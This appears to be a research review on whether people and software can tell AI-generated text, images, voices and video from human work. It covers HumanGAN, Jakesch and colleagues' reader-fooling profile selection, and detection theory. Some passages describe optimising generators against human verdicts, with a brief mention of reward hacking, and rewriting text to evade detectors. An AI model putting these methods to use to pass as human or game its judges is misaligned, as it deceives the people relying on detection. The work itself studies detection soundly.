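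The rating question also limits the result. Listeners rated sounds from very unnatural to very natural, but weren't asked whether a person had made them. All the sounds in the map were synthetic, including those in the region typical of real speakers. Listeners tolerated much more variation in two properties of a vowel than real speakers show, but they might not accept the same sounds within a sentence, where other clues would be available.

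HumanGAN trained only the generator, whereas the original contest trained both sides. The generator learned from listeners' ratings, but nobody showed the listeners real voices for comparison or told them how the sounds were changing. The training score didn't use real voices either, so nothing pushed the generator to match their true range. It could score highest by repeatedly producing whichever sounds the listeners rated highest.

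In a follow-up, *HumanACGAN*, Ueda, Fujii and colleagues (2021) asked listeners to compare versions of two vowels, /i/ and /e/, and say which was more natural and which sounded more like the intended vowel. For both questions, the range that people accepted was again wider than the real one, and training raised both kinds of rating. In a second follow-up, *HumanDiffusion*, Ueda, Takamichi and colleagues (2023) collected ratings from 150 listeners and trained a network to predict both the ratings and the direction of improvement, so that it could replace the listeners, like a reward model. When the researchers ran HumanGAN against this network for 10,000 steps, far more than live listeners could have judged, the generator's output collapsed onto a small region of highly rated sounds.

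To remedy this, they added a random movement to each step, which kept the sounds spread over the whole accepted range. The resulting sounds had about nine times the variance of real voices on both measures. Forty listeners gave them an average of 69 out of 100 for naturalness, compared with 73 for sounds from the real range.

Software could have told those two sets of sounds apart quite easily. If both follow normal curves, the best discriminator would label a sound as generated whenever it lies more than about 2.2 standard deviations from the average real voice. On an equal mix of the two sets, this rule would be right about 84% of the time using the two measurements alone. The listeners hardly objected to the same sounds. A generator that learns only from what people accept can drift far from real speech without its judges objecting.

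### Text that passes with people and fails with software

Written text shows a similar split, even where nobody has trained the generator on human verdicts. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and developers must choose how to pick from them. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) compared three methods using GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3. The first picks from all 50,000 or so tokens in proportion to their probability. *Top-k* sampling picks from only the k most probable tokens, in this case 40. *Nucleus* sampling picks from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 96%.

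A generator that samples from the full list of possible next words occasionally picks a very improbable one, which can derail a sentence, and readers notice quickly. Top-k sampling prevents these mistakes by choosing only from the k most probable words, but the text then contains too many common words. Up to 80% of the first tokens chosen by top-k came from the 500 most common ones, while human writing needs at least 1,100 different tokens to reach the same share. Software detects this difference easily, but readers miss it because they don't count words.

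Ippolito and colleagues trained a software detector for each method and gave the same task to university students, who had first worked through ten examples as a group. These are the results for passages of 192 tokens, where guessing would score 50%:

| How GPT-2 picked its words | Software accuracy | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k (40 most probable tokens) | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus (96% of probability) | 81% | 77% |
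| All tokens | 79% | 71% |

Top-k text was the hardest for the students to detect and the easiest for the software. Nucleus text was no harder for the students than text sampled from the full list, even though nucleus sampling also cuts off improbable words. The students saw only 50 passages of each kind, and the researchers treated those two methods as equally difficult for people. The evidence for a trade-off between fooling people and fooling software therefore comes mainly from top-k, which cuts off far more words than the other methods.

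The students and the software also made different mistakes. The students recognized machine text when it drifted off topic or contained obvious falsehoods, such as placing the "information hub of the nation's capital" in Atlanta. They often mistook human passages for machine text when the passages contained leftover web formatting. They missed fluent machine text with no visible errors, even when the software flagged it. Some students did much better than others, and the best scored 85% or more. Crowdworkers who had not seen the ten examples scored about 50%.

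The software's advantage depended on how the text was sampled. A detector trained on top-k text was right only 44% of the time on text sampled from the full list, and one trained on the full list was right 48% of the time on top-k text. A developer can therefore defeat a previously accurate detector by changing one setting, without changing the model. Training the detector on a mixture of all three kinds of text helped.

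Ippolito and colleagues argued that improvements in how models pick words had mostly served to fool human readers. The developers acted as the human discriminator by adopting settings that produced text they thought looked better. Those settings happened to remove some of the tells that other people relied on.

### Predicting what readers will believe

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, returned to using people's verdicts, this time to try to fool readers directly. In six experiments, 4,600 participants read short online personal profiles. The human profiles came from Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on the job site Guru. The researchers generated the fake profiles with GPT-2 fine-tuned on the Airbnb profiles and GPT-3 fine-tuned on the others. Half of the profiles in the main experiments were AI-generated.

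In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. Half of those who judged dating profiles could earn a $3 bonus, on top of a $1.40 fee, for getting at least nine of twelve right, but they did no better than the rest. Half of those who judged freelancers' profiles learned after each answer whether it was correct, which did not help either. Nobody saw more than twelve profiles, however, so this is weak evidence about the effect of long practice. Experience with technology made no difference to accuracy, and people over 50 did very slightly better than younger ones.

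Although these scores were close to 50%, participants weren't answering at random, because they agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would produce. This meant that many of them were using the same cues, and that these cues were not helping. To find the cues, Jakesch and colleagues measured about 180 features of the profiles and had 1,300 other people mark which profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They then checked which features correlated with participants judging a profile to be AI-generated, and which correlated with the profile actually being AI-generated.

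| Feature of the profile | Readers associated it with | Actually more common in |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical or repetitive content | AI | AI profiles |
| Grammatical errors, long words, rare word pairs | AI | Human profiles |
| Contractions such as "I'm" | People | AI profiles |
| First-person pronouns, family topics, talk of the past | People | Neither |

Some signs of AI writing were real. Labeling a profile as AI-generated if at least one in three of the separate raters had called it nonsensical or repetitive gave the right answer 58.8% of the time. Participants who had to say directly whether a profile was AI-generated were right 51.7% of the time, because they also relied on misleading signs. Hartwig and Bond had concluded that lie detection fails mainly because good signs are scarce. With these profiles, scarce signs and misleading ones both reduced accuracy. The misleading signs lowered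 it by several percentage points, but even the rule that avoided them was wrong for about two profiles in five.

Mistakes that readers share can be predicted. Jakesch and colleagues trained two models to predict participants' verdicts. One used a short list of features, and the other, a small version of GPT-2, used the text itself. The models correctly predicted 57.6% and 58.1% of verdicts, respectively, on profiles they had not trained on. The researchers then had the generators write a large number of new profiles, ranked them by how likely readers were to call them human, and kept the top fifth. They mixed a random sample of these with real profiles and ordinary AI ones and showed them to new participants.

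Participants judged the selected profiles to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by people and 51.6% for ordinary AI profiles. The figure was 71% for freelancers' profiles, where the researchers combined both prediction models.

Such weak predictions can have a large effect because a single reader's verdict is mostly noise, while the selection works on averages. Suppose the rate at which readers call a profile human varies across profiles along a normal curve centered on 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Someone who knew every profile's exact rate would still predict only 58% of individual verdicts correctly, because readers disagree about the same profile. But readers would call the top fifth of those profiles human 64% of the time. A prediction accuracy of 58% may therefore mean that the model has learned nearly everything that readers have in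 common.

Jakesch and colleagues left the generators unchanged for this test and used the prediction model to discard four out of five profiles. Selection can only find what a generator already writes fairly often, which limits the gain. Training on the same predictions would make profiles like the selected ones more common and could produce ones that the original model would hardly ever write. It could also lead to reward hacking, with profiles that score well on the prediction model but strike readers as absurd.

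Readers suspected 34.3% of the selected AI profiles and 48.3% of the real ones, counting "not sure" as suspicion. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about −0.36. The negative value means that readers responded to a real difference between the two groups but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who reversed all of their verdicts would have been right 57% of the time on an equal mix of AI and real profiles.

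The selection created a new clue, since warm first-person profiles about family life would now be more common among fake profiles than among real ones. Readers who learned this could in principle use it to spot fakes. The participants had no chance to do so, because they each judged at most 16 profiles and saw their results only after the experiment ended.

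## How well untrained people detect AI output, 2019–2026

In most detection experiments, developers had made the generators better at producing realistic output but had not trained them on the participants' verdicts. These experiments therefore measure how well untrained people cope with ordinary improvements in generators, which should be easier than coping with a generator that adapts to their judgments. Crowdworkers who judged GPT-2's text in 2019 without first seeing examples did no better than guessing, and neither did the people who read profiles in Jakesch and colleagues' 2023 study. Average accuracy in recent studies ranges from about 50% to 85%, and much of that spread comes from differences in test design.

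### Images

The best evidence of a decline comes from the research group Epoch AI. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults identify images from early versions of Midjourney, a popular image generator, about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025. Högemann and colleagues (2025) also found large differences between models in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, which tested 104 adults on landscapes, buildings and interiors. Participants caught 64% of the AI images overall but only 29% of those from a model called FLUX.1-dev.

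Results from different research teams do not decline steadily, however. *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) tested people on generators available by early 2023. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, used generators from 2024. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, used Midjourney version 7, and *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* used two generators available in July 2025. The table shows the studies' average results and the d′ values they imply.

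| Experiment | AI images called AI | Real images called real | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing is not always believing* | 56% | 67% | 0.6 |
| Kamali and colleagues | 76% | 74% | 1.3 |
| *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* | 85% | 86% | 2.1 |
| Pavão | 52% | 56% | 0.2 |

The generator's age does not explain the difference between the last two rows. Both experiments were online quizzes in which volunteers judged 20 pictures of people, one at a time. They differed mainly in how the researchers obtained the AI images. Pavão took captions from real photographs on the web, ran each one through Midjourney several times and kept the most realistic result. Pavão notes that many of the rejected images looked artificial or stylized.

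The *Human Factors* experiment had no such selection step. Each generator received a real portrait, wrote a prompt to recreate it and produced an image from that prompt. Participants often said afterwards that they looked for a painting-like appearance or odd texture. Among phone users, those who named texture scored 4 percentage points higher than others of the same age and sex who otherwise reported the same cues. Pavão's selection probably removed many of the images with these signs. The *Human Factors* participants also did four practice trials with the answers shown, which may have helped them a little.

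*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 287,000 judgments from over 12,500 people who took Microsoft's online quiz "Real or Not", and found that 62% were correct. People did best on portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) reports accuracy of 65% for images of people, 59% for landscapes, and 63% for AI images alone.

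### Scenes, viewing time and hand-picked images

Kamali and colleagues ran the most informative of these experiments, because they varied the conditions and had many participants. They generated more than 3,000 images based on scenes in real photographs and kept 450 that did not look AI-made at first glance. Visitors to a public website judged these alongside 149 real photographs and saw the correct answer after each one. A second phase added more images, and 50,444 people took part in total.

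Kamali and colleagues concluded that more complex scenes are easier to judge, but the effect was small and uneven. People caught 73% of AI portraits, 77% of full-length pictures of one person, 76% of posed groups and 73% of candid groups, which were the most complex scenes. The difference was clearer among the most convincing fakes. About 16% of the AI portraits were among the hardest tenth of images, compared with 3% of the posed groups. A portrait usually has a simple pose and a blurred background, which leaves fewer places for a visible mistake. These results are compatible with the Microsoft quiz, where landscapes were the harder category, because this study's images all showed people.

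Viewing time mattered more. After the first five images, the website showed each image for a randomly chosen time. People correctly identified about 72% of both the AI and the real images after one second, and about 77% of both after five. At 20 seconds they identified 82% of AI images, while accuracy on real ones had stopped rising. This implies that d′ rose from about 1.2 to 1.7, so people got better at telling the images apart and weren't just calling more of them AI.

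Some signs of AI generation take longer to notice because they are outside the image's main subject, such as a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Kamali and colleagues call objects that could not work as shown *functional implausibilities*. They found them in 59% of the harder AI images they examined, but only 21% of participants' comments mentioned them, compared with 61% for bodies and faces. Viewing time mattered most for images with these flaws. In one case, 27% of viewers recognized the image as AI after one second and 70% did after 20 seconds. People scrolling through a social media feed look at each image for closer to one second than 20.

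Pavão also found that quick answers were close to chance and slower ones were more accurate. But participants chose their own pace, so those who took longer may have been more careful in general. In the *Human Factors* experiment, people correctly identified AI images faster than real ones, perhaps because they could stop looking once they spotted an obvious sign of AI.

In the second phase, Kamali and colleagues measured how much harder the fakes were to detect because they had been hand-picked. They took 39 of the chosen images, ran the same prompts again at least 11 times each, and showed people all 482 results. The chosen images were harder to detect than 84% of the unselected ones. When people had originally detected a chosen image 30% to 50% of the time, they detected its new versions 31 percentage points more often on average. The gap was only 4 points for images that people had detected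 more than 80% of the time. Part of that pattern would appear anyway, because the hardest images in any set are partly lucky results that a second attempt will seldom match. But 35 of the 39 chosen images were harder to detect than the average new version, so the selection did make a difference.

Hand-picked images are a fair test of whether people can spot fraud, because a fraudster needs only one convincing picture and can discard the rest. Pavão argues that people who share AI images online usually choose the best ones too. Unselected images are a better test for cases where a program posts thousands of pictures that nobody checks. Jakesch and colleagues selected profiles in a similar way to hand-picking, but they used a model of other people's verdicts instead of their own judgment.

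### Text

Untrained readers generally do worse with text than viewers do with images. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, who rated news items on a sliding scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average ratings of machine-written and human-written items differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Average ratings for all six language models, including small ones that anyone can download, were close to the middle of the scale. The result agrees with earlier research that Loth and colleagues cite, including a 2021 paper by Clark and colleagues, which found that readers performed close to chance.

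Their comparison is less precise than the number of judgments suggests, because about 98% of the items were machine-written. If people saw items in that proportion, only about 46 judgments were of human writing. The true difference could then be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.33 standard deviations, which rules out a strong ability to tell human from machine writing, but not a weak one. The measure d is also smaller than d′ would be for a typical reader, because some of the spread in the ratings comes from people using the scale differently.

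*Is it Cake or is it AI?* covers 30 papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them on text. Only two of its 24 estimates of accuracy on text were clearly better than chance (50%), compared with three of seven for images. However, the review based the uncertainty of each estimate only on the number of judges, regardless of how many items each person judged. Two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy program identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their result doesn't count as clearly better than chance because the uncertainty range for two judges is about 33% to 100%. More than half of the text papers had 21 judges or fewer.

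The larger experiments on text are a better guide, and they also show low accuracy. In one, 576 Hungarian readers correctly judged whether a story was written by a human or an AI 66% of the time. In another, 565 Americans judged whether social media accounts belonged to bots or people, and did essentially no better than chance. University lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones, which implies a d′ of about 0.5. Frequent chatbot users are the main exception, but few of these experiments looked for them.

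Talking with the model doesn't necessarily make detection easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute text conversation. Calculating sensitivity from this figure also requires knowing how often they recognized a real human partner.

### Voice and video

Results for voice depend heavily on what listeners are asked. Listeners scored above chance in all three voice experiments in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*. In the one by Yoon, Oh and Kent (2026), 36 Korean listeners correctly identified a voice as real or artificial 75% of the time. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which people mistook an AI clone of someone's voice for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

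These two findings are compatible. A listener can believe a recording is of a particular person and still notice, if asked, that it sounds artificial. Someone who gets a call from a supposed relative will probably think first about who is calling, whereas the listeners in the experiment knew that some voices were artificial, so the 75% figure may overstate how well people would do in such a call. The figure also comes from a very small group. In a somewhat larger experiment with 50 British listeners, Lavan and colleagues (2025) concluded that, under certain conditions, people could not accurately tell AI voices from real recordings.

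For video, the best recent figures are the 62% accuracy and d′ of 0.66 from *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that output combining video, sound and text seems easier to detect than text or sound alone. A fake video can have errors in movement, speech or their timing, so there are more ways for it to be wrong. Even so, participants in *Sure Enough to Share?* did worse with video than Kamali and colleagues' participants did with still images. The two studies used different people and different material, so this does not show that video is harder in general.

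### Why quiz scores are hard to compare

Detection scores depend on which human items researchers select, as well as which AI ones. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* describes an online quiz that used only prestigious human art and left out AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands. The median score was 60%. The quiz's author warned that this selection made the quiz unrepresentative of a world where many AI images have such errors. Some of the hardest pictures in Microsoft's quiz were real photographs with unusual lighting. A quiz with many such photographs will produce lower scores, even if its AI images are no more realistic.

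Researchers also leave out items after seeing the results. Kamali and colleagues wanted to study ambiguous images, so they dropped 68 AI images and 4 real ones that people had judged correctly more than 90% of the time. Including these would have raised the average by a few points. Their earlier choice of realistic fakes had lowered it, and telling people the answers may have raised it. The 76% in the table therefore applies to this set of images under these conditions, not to the output of 2024 generators as a whole.

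The form of the question changes the score too. Some researchers show one item and ask whether it is real or AI. Others use *forced choice*, showing a real and a generated item together and asking which is which, as Wang and colleagues did with chat messages. A pair gives the judge two pieces of evidence for one answer. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, and with Φ as the function that turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion, the expected scores are:

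single items, with no response bias: Φ(d′ / 2)

pairs: Φ(d′ / √2)

Someone with a d′ of 1 would score 69% on single items and 76% on pairs, a difference due entirely to the test format. Outside tests, people rarely see a fake next to its real counterpart.

People taking a quiz also know that fakes are present. In an experiment on text conversations described in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, people who had been told that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not been told. Only 21 people took part, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A warning can also make people call more things AI. Kamali and colleagues' participants at first called 63% of images fake, although this tendency shrank after a few images.

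Publication dates can also mislead. Loth and colleagues published in 2026, but their models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which date from 2022 and 2023. Roca and colleagues said that their 62% probably overestimates people's current ability, since new generators keep appearing. Yet the images people misjudged most often, 55% of the time, came from GANs, the oldest type of generator in their quiz. Roca and colleagues caution against attributing this to the GAN design, because the look of an image depends on the training data. A GAN trained only on ordinary photographs of faces can copy that one kind of picture closely, while a newer, more versatile generator may give its portraits a recognizable polish.

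### Learning and fatigue during a test

Loth and colleagues found that people's accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 news items in a test and declined after about 30. They attributed the decline to mental fatigue. The finding is plausible, but the data behind it are weak. They report that all 1,054 people judged at least five items, which would require at least 5,270 judgments, but they report only 2,318, or about two per person. It is therefore unclear how many people ever reached a thirtieth item.

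The early improvement may not be a gain in sensitivity either. When 98% of items are machine-written, people can raise their scores just by answering "machine" more often. The people who continue past 30 items may also differ from those who stop early, so the average could change simply because of who remains. To reduce this problem, Kamali and colleagues compared people only on their first ten images and left out anyone who had seen fewer.

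Pavão's volunteers could retake the quiz, and 165 people completed 233 sessions. Average accuracy was 53.3% in first sessions and 53.8% across all sessions, so people gained little from repeating the test. Most retook it once or not at all, so this is weak evidence about longer practice.

### Has everyday exposure kept up with better generators?

The fall from 71% to 54% in Epoch AI's results suggests that newer images are harder to detect. It doesn't show that people have become worse at detection, and they may even have improved. Suppose viewers in 2022 caught 65% of that year's AI images, and viewers in 2026 catch 75% of those same images but only 54% of new ones. People would have improved by 10 points on the old images, even though their score on current images fell by 11. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show the same images to new groups of people every year,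 along with real photographs to measure false alarms. None of the experiments described here did this.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* suggests that human accuracy has not improved enough to keep pace with generators, but the review includes only papers from 2025 and 2026, so it can't measure a trend by itself. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* raises the possibility that people have partly adapted through exposure. Kamali and colleagues note that earlier research, including a 2022 paper by Nightingale and Farid, found GAN portraits indistinguishable from real ones, whereas the *Human Factors* participants were right about 85% of the time. But the generators and photographs had also changed, and the paper states that its results do not demonstrate improvement over time.

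Comparisons between people with more and less exposure to AI content give only limited evidence that exposure improves detection. In the *Human Factors* experiment, people who said they saw AI content more often were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.25 among phone users and 0.13 among computer users. Adjusting for age, confidence and other factors made the link among phone users much weaker. Högemann and colleagues found no significant effect of using AI tools. Age had a much stronger association with accuracy. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, which uses the *Human Factors* data, gives an average accuracy of 72% for people in their fifties and 66% for those in their sixties. Younger people may have seen more AI images, but they may also have sharper eyesight or more practice with online quizzes.

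People may learn little from everyday exposure to AI output if they seldom discover which fakes fooled them, just as they seldom discover which lies did. Pavão suggests that this lack of feedback makes people overconfident, although the experiment did not test the idea.

Interpreting a falling detection rate also requires the false-alarm rate, the share of real photographs that people flag as AI. Someone who flagged 54% of AI images but only 20% of real photographs would still be distinguishing them better than chance, with a d′ of about 0.9. As AI images lose their obvious flaws, people might become more willing to answer "real", which alone would lower the share they catch.

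Some people can do much better than chance even when the group average is near it. Among people who judged at least ten images for Kamali and colleagues, 34% got at least nine of the first ten right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Chow and colleagues (2026) found that some people are consistently better than others at recognizing AI faces.

We also can't predict from the decline what would happen if developers trained generators on people's verdicts. General progress removes some tells as a side effect and can introduce others, such as the painting-like look of the 2025 portraits. Training on verdicts would instead target the tells people use. Kamali and colleagues got part of this effect without training, by keeping only about one image in seven.

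## What the theory of detection permits, 2023

A reader who scores 50% on a detection test may be reading text that no judge could tell from human writing, or may be overlooking the differences. In the spring of 2023 two research groups, both largely at the University of Maryland, worked out what the best possible judge could do. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that reliable detection would become harder as language models improved. A month later Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that detection is nearly always possible. The two groups' theorems are compatible and use the same measure of how much two kinds of text differ.

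### Total variation distance

That measure is the *total variation distance*, or TV. Take any property that a text might have, and compare how often AI texts and human texts have it. TV is the largest gap that any property, or combination of properties, can produce. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the definition in symbols, with M for machine text, H for human text and E for the property:

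TV(M, H) = max over E of |P_M(E) − P_H(E)|

Adding up the differences in probability over all possible texts and halving the total gives the same number. A TV of 0 means that the two sources are identical, and a TV of 1 means that they never produce the same text. Suppose essays differ only in how they open:

| Opening | Human essays | AI essays |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdote | 50% | 40% |
| Statistic | 30% | 30% |
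| Definition | 20% | 30% |

The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, so TV is 0.1. On an equal mix of human and AI texts, a judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between hits and false alarms:

accuracy = ½ × (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate)

That gap can't exceed TV, so the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, or 55% for these essays. A judge can reach it by calling every essay that opens with a definition "AI" and every other essay "human", which catches 30% of AI essays and wrongly flags 20% of human ones. In general, the best judge picks the source more likely to have produced the text, much like the ideal GAN discriminator. If the judge's impressions follow normal curves, a TV of 0.1 corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.25, slightly higher than people achieve when detecting lies.

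### The limit on a single text

Sadasivan and colleagues stated their limit in terms of the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms as the judge's cut-off moves. It equals the probability that the judge rates a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. At every cut-off, the hit rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. The area under the highest curve that obeys this rule is the limit:

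AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.1, the AUROC can be at most 0.595. Even the best judge may fall short of that limit, and would reach only 0.565 on the essays above. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. To catch 90% of AI essays while accusing only 1% of honest students, a university would need a TV of at least 0.89.

The theorem holds for any two sources of text, so it doesn't show how far apart human and AI writing are. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that more advanced models produce text closer to human text, and offered two pieces of evidence. They trained small neural networks on an invented language of three-token sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly. The TV between the language and the networks' output fell as the networks grew. For real text, they divided all tokens into five groups, replaced each token with its group's label, and compared the label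 sequences in GPT-2's output with those in web pages. The sequences from larger versions of GPT-2 were closer to those from the web pages.

The result for real text is weak evidence, because the labels discard most of what a text contains. The distance between label sequences can't be larger than the distance between the texts, but it can shrink while the texts stay equally far apart. GPT-2 was also trained only to predict text, whereas developers train chatbots further on people's preferences. Yuan and colleagues showed that this further training can move a model's output away from human writing.

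Detection scores give a minimum for TV but no maximum. If a judge is right 88% of the time on a balanced test, TV must be at least 0.76. If a judge does no better than guessing, TV may still be large, because the judge may be poor at the task. Garland (2026) makes this point about detection software in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. In Russell and colleagues' experiments, the majority verdicts of frequent chatbot users were nearly perfect, which implies a TV close to 1 for the articles they judged, although people who rarely used chatbots for writing were close to guessing.

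Differences between human writers also limit detection, even if AI models stop improving. Garland considers a university that receives one essay from a student whose usual style it doesn't know. Suppose that 10% of students write so much like an AI model that the total variation distance (TV) between their essays and its output is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then flag at least 75% of those students' honest essays, or at least 750 if 10,000 students each submit one honest essay. If the university capped the false-alarm rate at 1% for every student, the detector could catch no more than 6% of AI essays. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how many students write this way.

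### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty and colleagues accepted the limit on a single text but noted that judges often have more than one. Someone who wants to know whether a bot runs a social media account can read all of its posts. Suppose a judge is right about 55% of individual posts, whether a person or a bot wrote them, and the errors are independent. The judge then goes by the majority of the verdicts. For an odd number of posts n, the chance that the majority is right is approximately:

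Φ(0.05 × √n / √(0.55 × 0.45))

| Posts judged | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 271 | 95% |

So roughly 270 posts are enough for the judge to be right 95% of the time. The number needed grows with 1/TV². If TV fell from 0.1 to 0.05, so that the judge was right about only 52.5% of single posts, it would take about 1,080.

A majority vote works here because the judge makes both kinds of error equally often. It would fail with the essays because the best rule flags only 30% of AI essays, so the majority verdict on a large pile would almost always be "human". The proof by Chakraborty and colleagues avoids this problem by having the judge pick the property with the largest gap between the two sources, count the texts that have it, and set a cut-off halfway between the shares expected from each source. For the essays, the judge would answer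 "AI" if more than a quarter of the pile opened with a definition. About 200 essays from one source would be enough for the judge to be right 95% of the time.

In one experiment, giving a simple detector two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Combining two independent scores, each with an AUROC of 0.73, would normally give only about 0.81, so something besides the second passage, such as different training data, probably helped.

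### When more texts stop helping

In a later version of their paper, Sadasivan and colleagues objected that sentences in the same document are often related, so they aren't independent samples. A teacher also can't ask a student for many essays just to check one, and a person may edit some of a bot's posts.

Even a small correlation between errors matters a great deal. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's errors on any two posts from the same account, then n posts are worth only this many independent ones:

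n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If errors have a correlation of 0.05, 270 posts are worth about 19 independent ones, and the majority verdict is right roughly 67% of the time instead of 95%. No number of posts is worth more than 20 independent ones. Errors can correlate in this way when a person writes like an AI model, because the judge will make the same mistake on post after post and grow more confident in the wrong answer.

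Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that detection remains possible, but takes more text, when sentences on the same topic depend on one another and different topics are independent. Their theorem doesn't cover a habit of style that runs through everything a person writes. Comparing new texts with the same person's earlier ones can help in that case. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, note that schools and online platforms often already have such earlier writing.

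They also tested whether many documents can expose a generator that is trying to avoid detection. Their program rewrote AI text in the styles of particular people, and none of the software detectors could reliably recognize a single rewritten document. When the detectors averaged their scores over more documents, they could tell AI text from human text again. Five blog posts were enough, but Reddit comments remained hard to detect even with 50.

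A judge would need more documents to expose a closer imitation. In *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) proved that rewritten AI text can come as close as desired to human writing in TV. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that a single number captures what is human about the writing on every topic. The remaining distance is at most proportional to one over the square root of the number of human examples, so four times as many examples would halve this limit. If the distance itself shrank at that rate, the number of texts the judge needs to notice it would grow in proportion to the number of human examples.

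### What a person can perceive

These theorems describe a judge who can use everything in a text. A person can use only a *percept*, meaning whatever they notice and remember about the item. If f is the function that turns an item into a percept, then:

TV(f(M), f(H)) ≤ TV(M, H)

A person judges an item by the percept it produces, so any property of the percept is also a property of the item. A person therefore has fewer properties to choose from than an ideal judge, and the largest gap they can find between two sources is no bigger than the largest the ideal judge can find. Lapses of attention and other random variation can only reduce it. Statisticians call this the *data-processing inequality*, and Chakraborty and colleagues used it to show that adding texts never makes two sources harder to separate.

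Suppose a reader notices only whether an essay opens with a statistic. If 30% of both human and AI essays do, the total variation distance (TV) between what the reader notices in the two groups is 0, even though the TV between the full essays is 0.1. Students similarly failed to use much of the difference between human text and GPT-2's top-k text. The software's accuracy implies a TV of at least 0.76, but the students' accuracy corresponds to a gap of only 0.28 between their hit rate and false-alarm rate.

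People can lose information again when they use what they perceive to judge whether a text came from an AI. The readers in Jakesch and colleagues' study, who misjudged the selected AI profiles, might have improved just by learning which clues suggested AI and which suggested a human, without noticing anything new.

A generator trained on human verdicts has to match only what affects those verdicts. If the reader who notices only statistics supplies the training signal, training does not push the generator to write fewer definitions. It could stop writing anecdotes and open 70% of its essays with definitions, and the reader would still see no difference. TV would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and software could then identify 75% of essays correctly. HumanGAN's vowels drifted in this way, spreading well beyond the range of real voices without listeners objecting.

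Training a person can change the function f. Once the reader learns to notice definitions, they can again use the full TV of 0.1. More viewing time can have a similar effect, as it did for Kamali and colleagues' participants. But training helps only if the difference is still in the item and people are able to perceive it. For example, training may never enable people to notice top-k's excess of common words.

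Learning a small difference also takes many labeled examples. Suppose someone suspects that opening with a definition is a sign of AI writing, and counts without error how many human and AI essays do so. They would need nearly 300 essays of each kind to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

### Judges with limited abilities

Theorists have studied similar limits in software judges. *Pseudointelligence* (2023) borrows from cryptography the idea that whether something looks random depends on the observer. A coin toss looks random to someone watching by eye, but not to someone with sensors and a computer fast enough to calculate how the coin will land.

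Sadasivan and colleagues needed this idea to defend their theorem. A model chooses words using pseudorandom numbers, which a formula generates from a starting value, so it can produce far fewer texts than it could with true randomness. Other researchers argued that this makes the TV between human and AI text almost 1. Sadasivan and colleagues answered that no fast program could exploit the difference without knowing the starting value. They defined a version of TV that counts only properties a fast program can check, and proved nearly the same limit for it. The percept argument does the same for properties a person can notice.

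A weak judge can also make a generator look better than it is. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) shows that a GAN's training can appear successful while its output remains far from the real data. According to the review *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a discriminator of a given size can't distinguish the full variety of real items from a limited collection of them. The size of that collection grows roughly in proportion to the discriminator's number of adjustable values. People who see only a few outputs can also miss this lack of variety. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes more generally that a small distance measured by a limited judge may mean only that the judge is too weak to see the difference.

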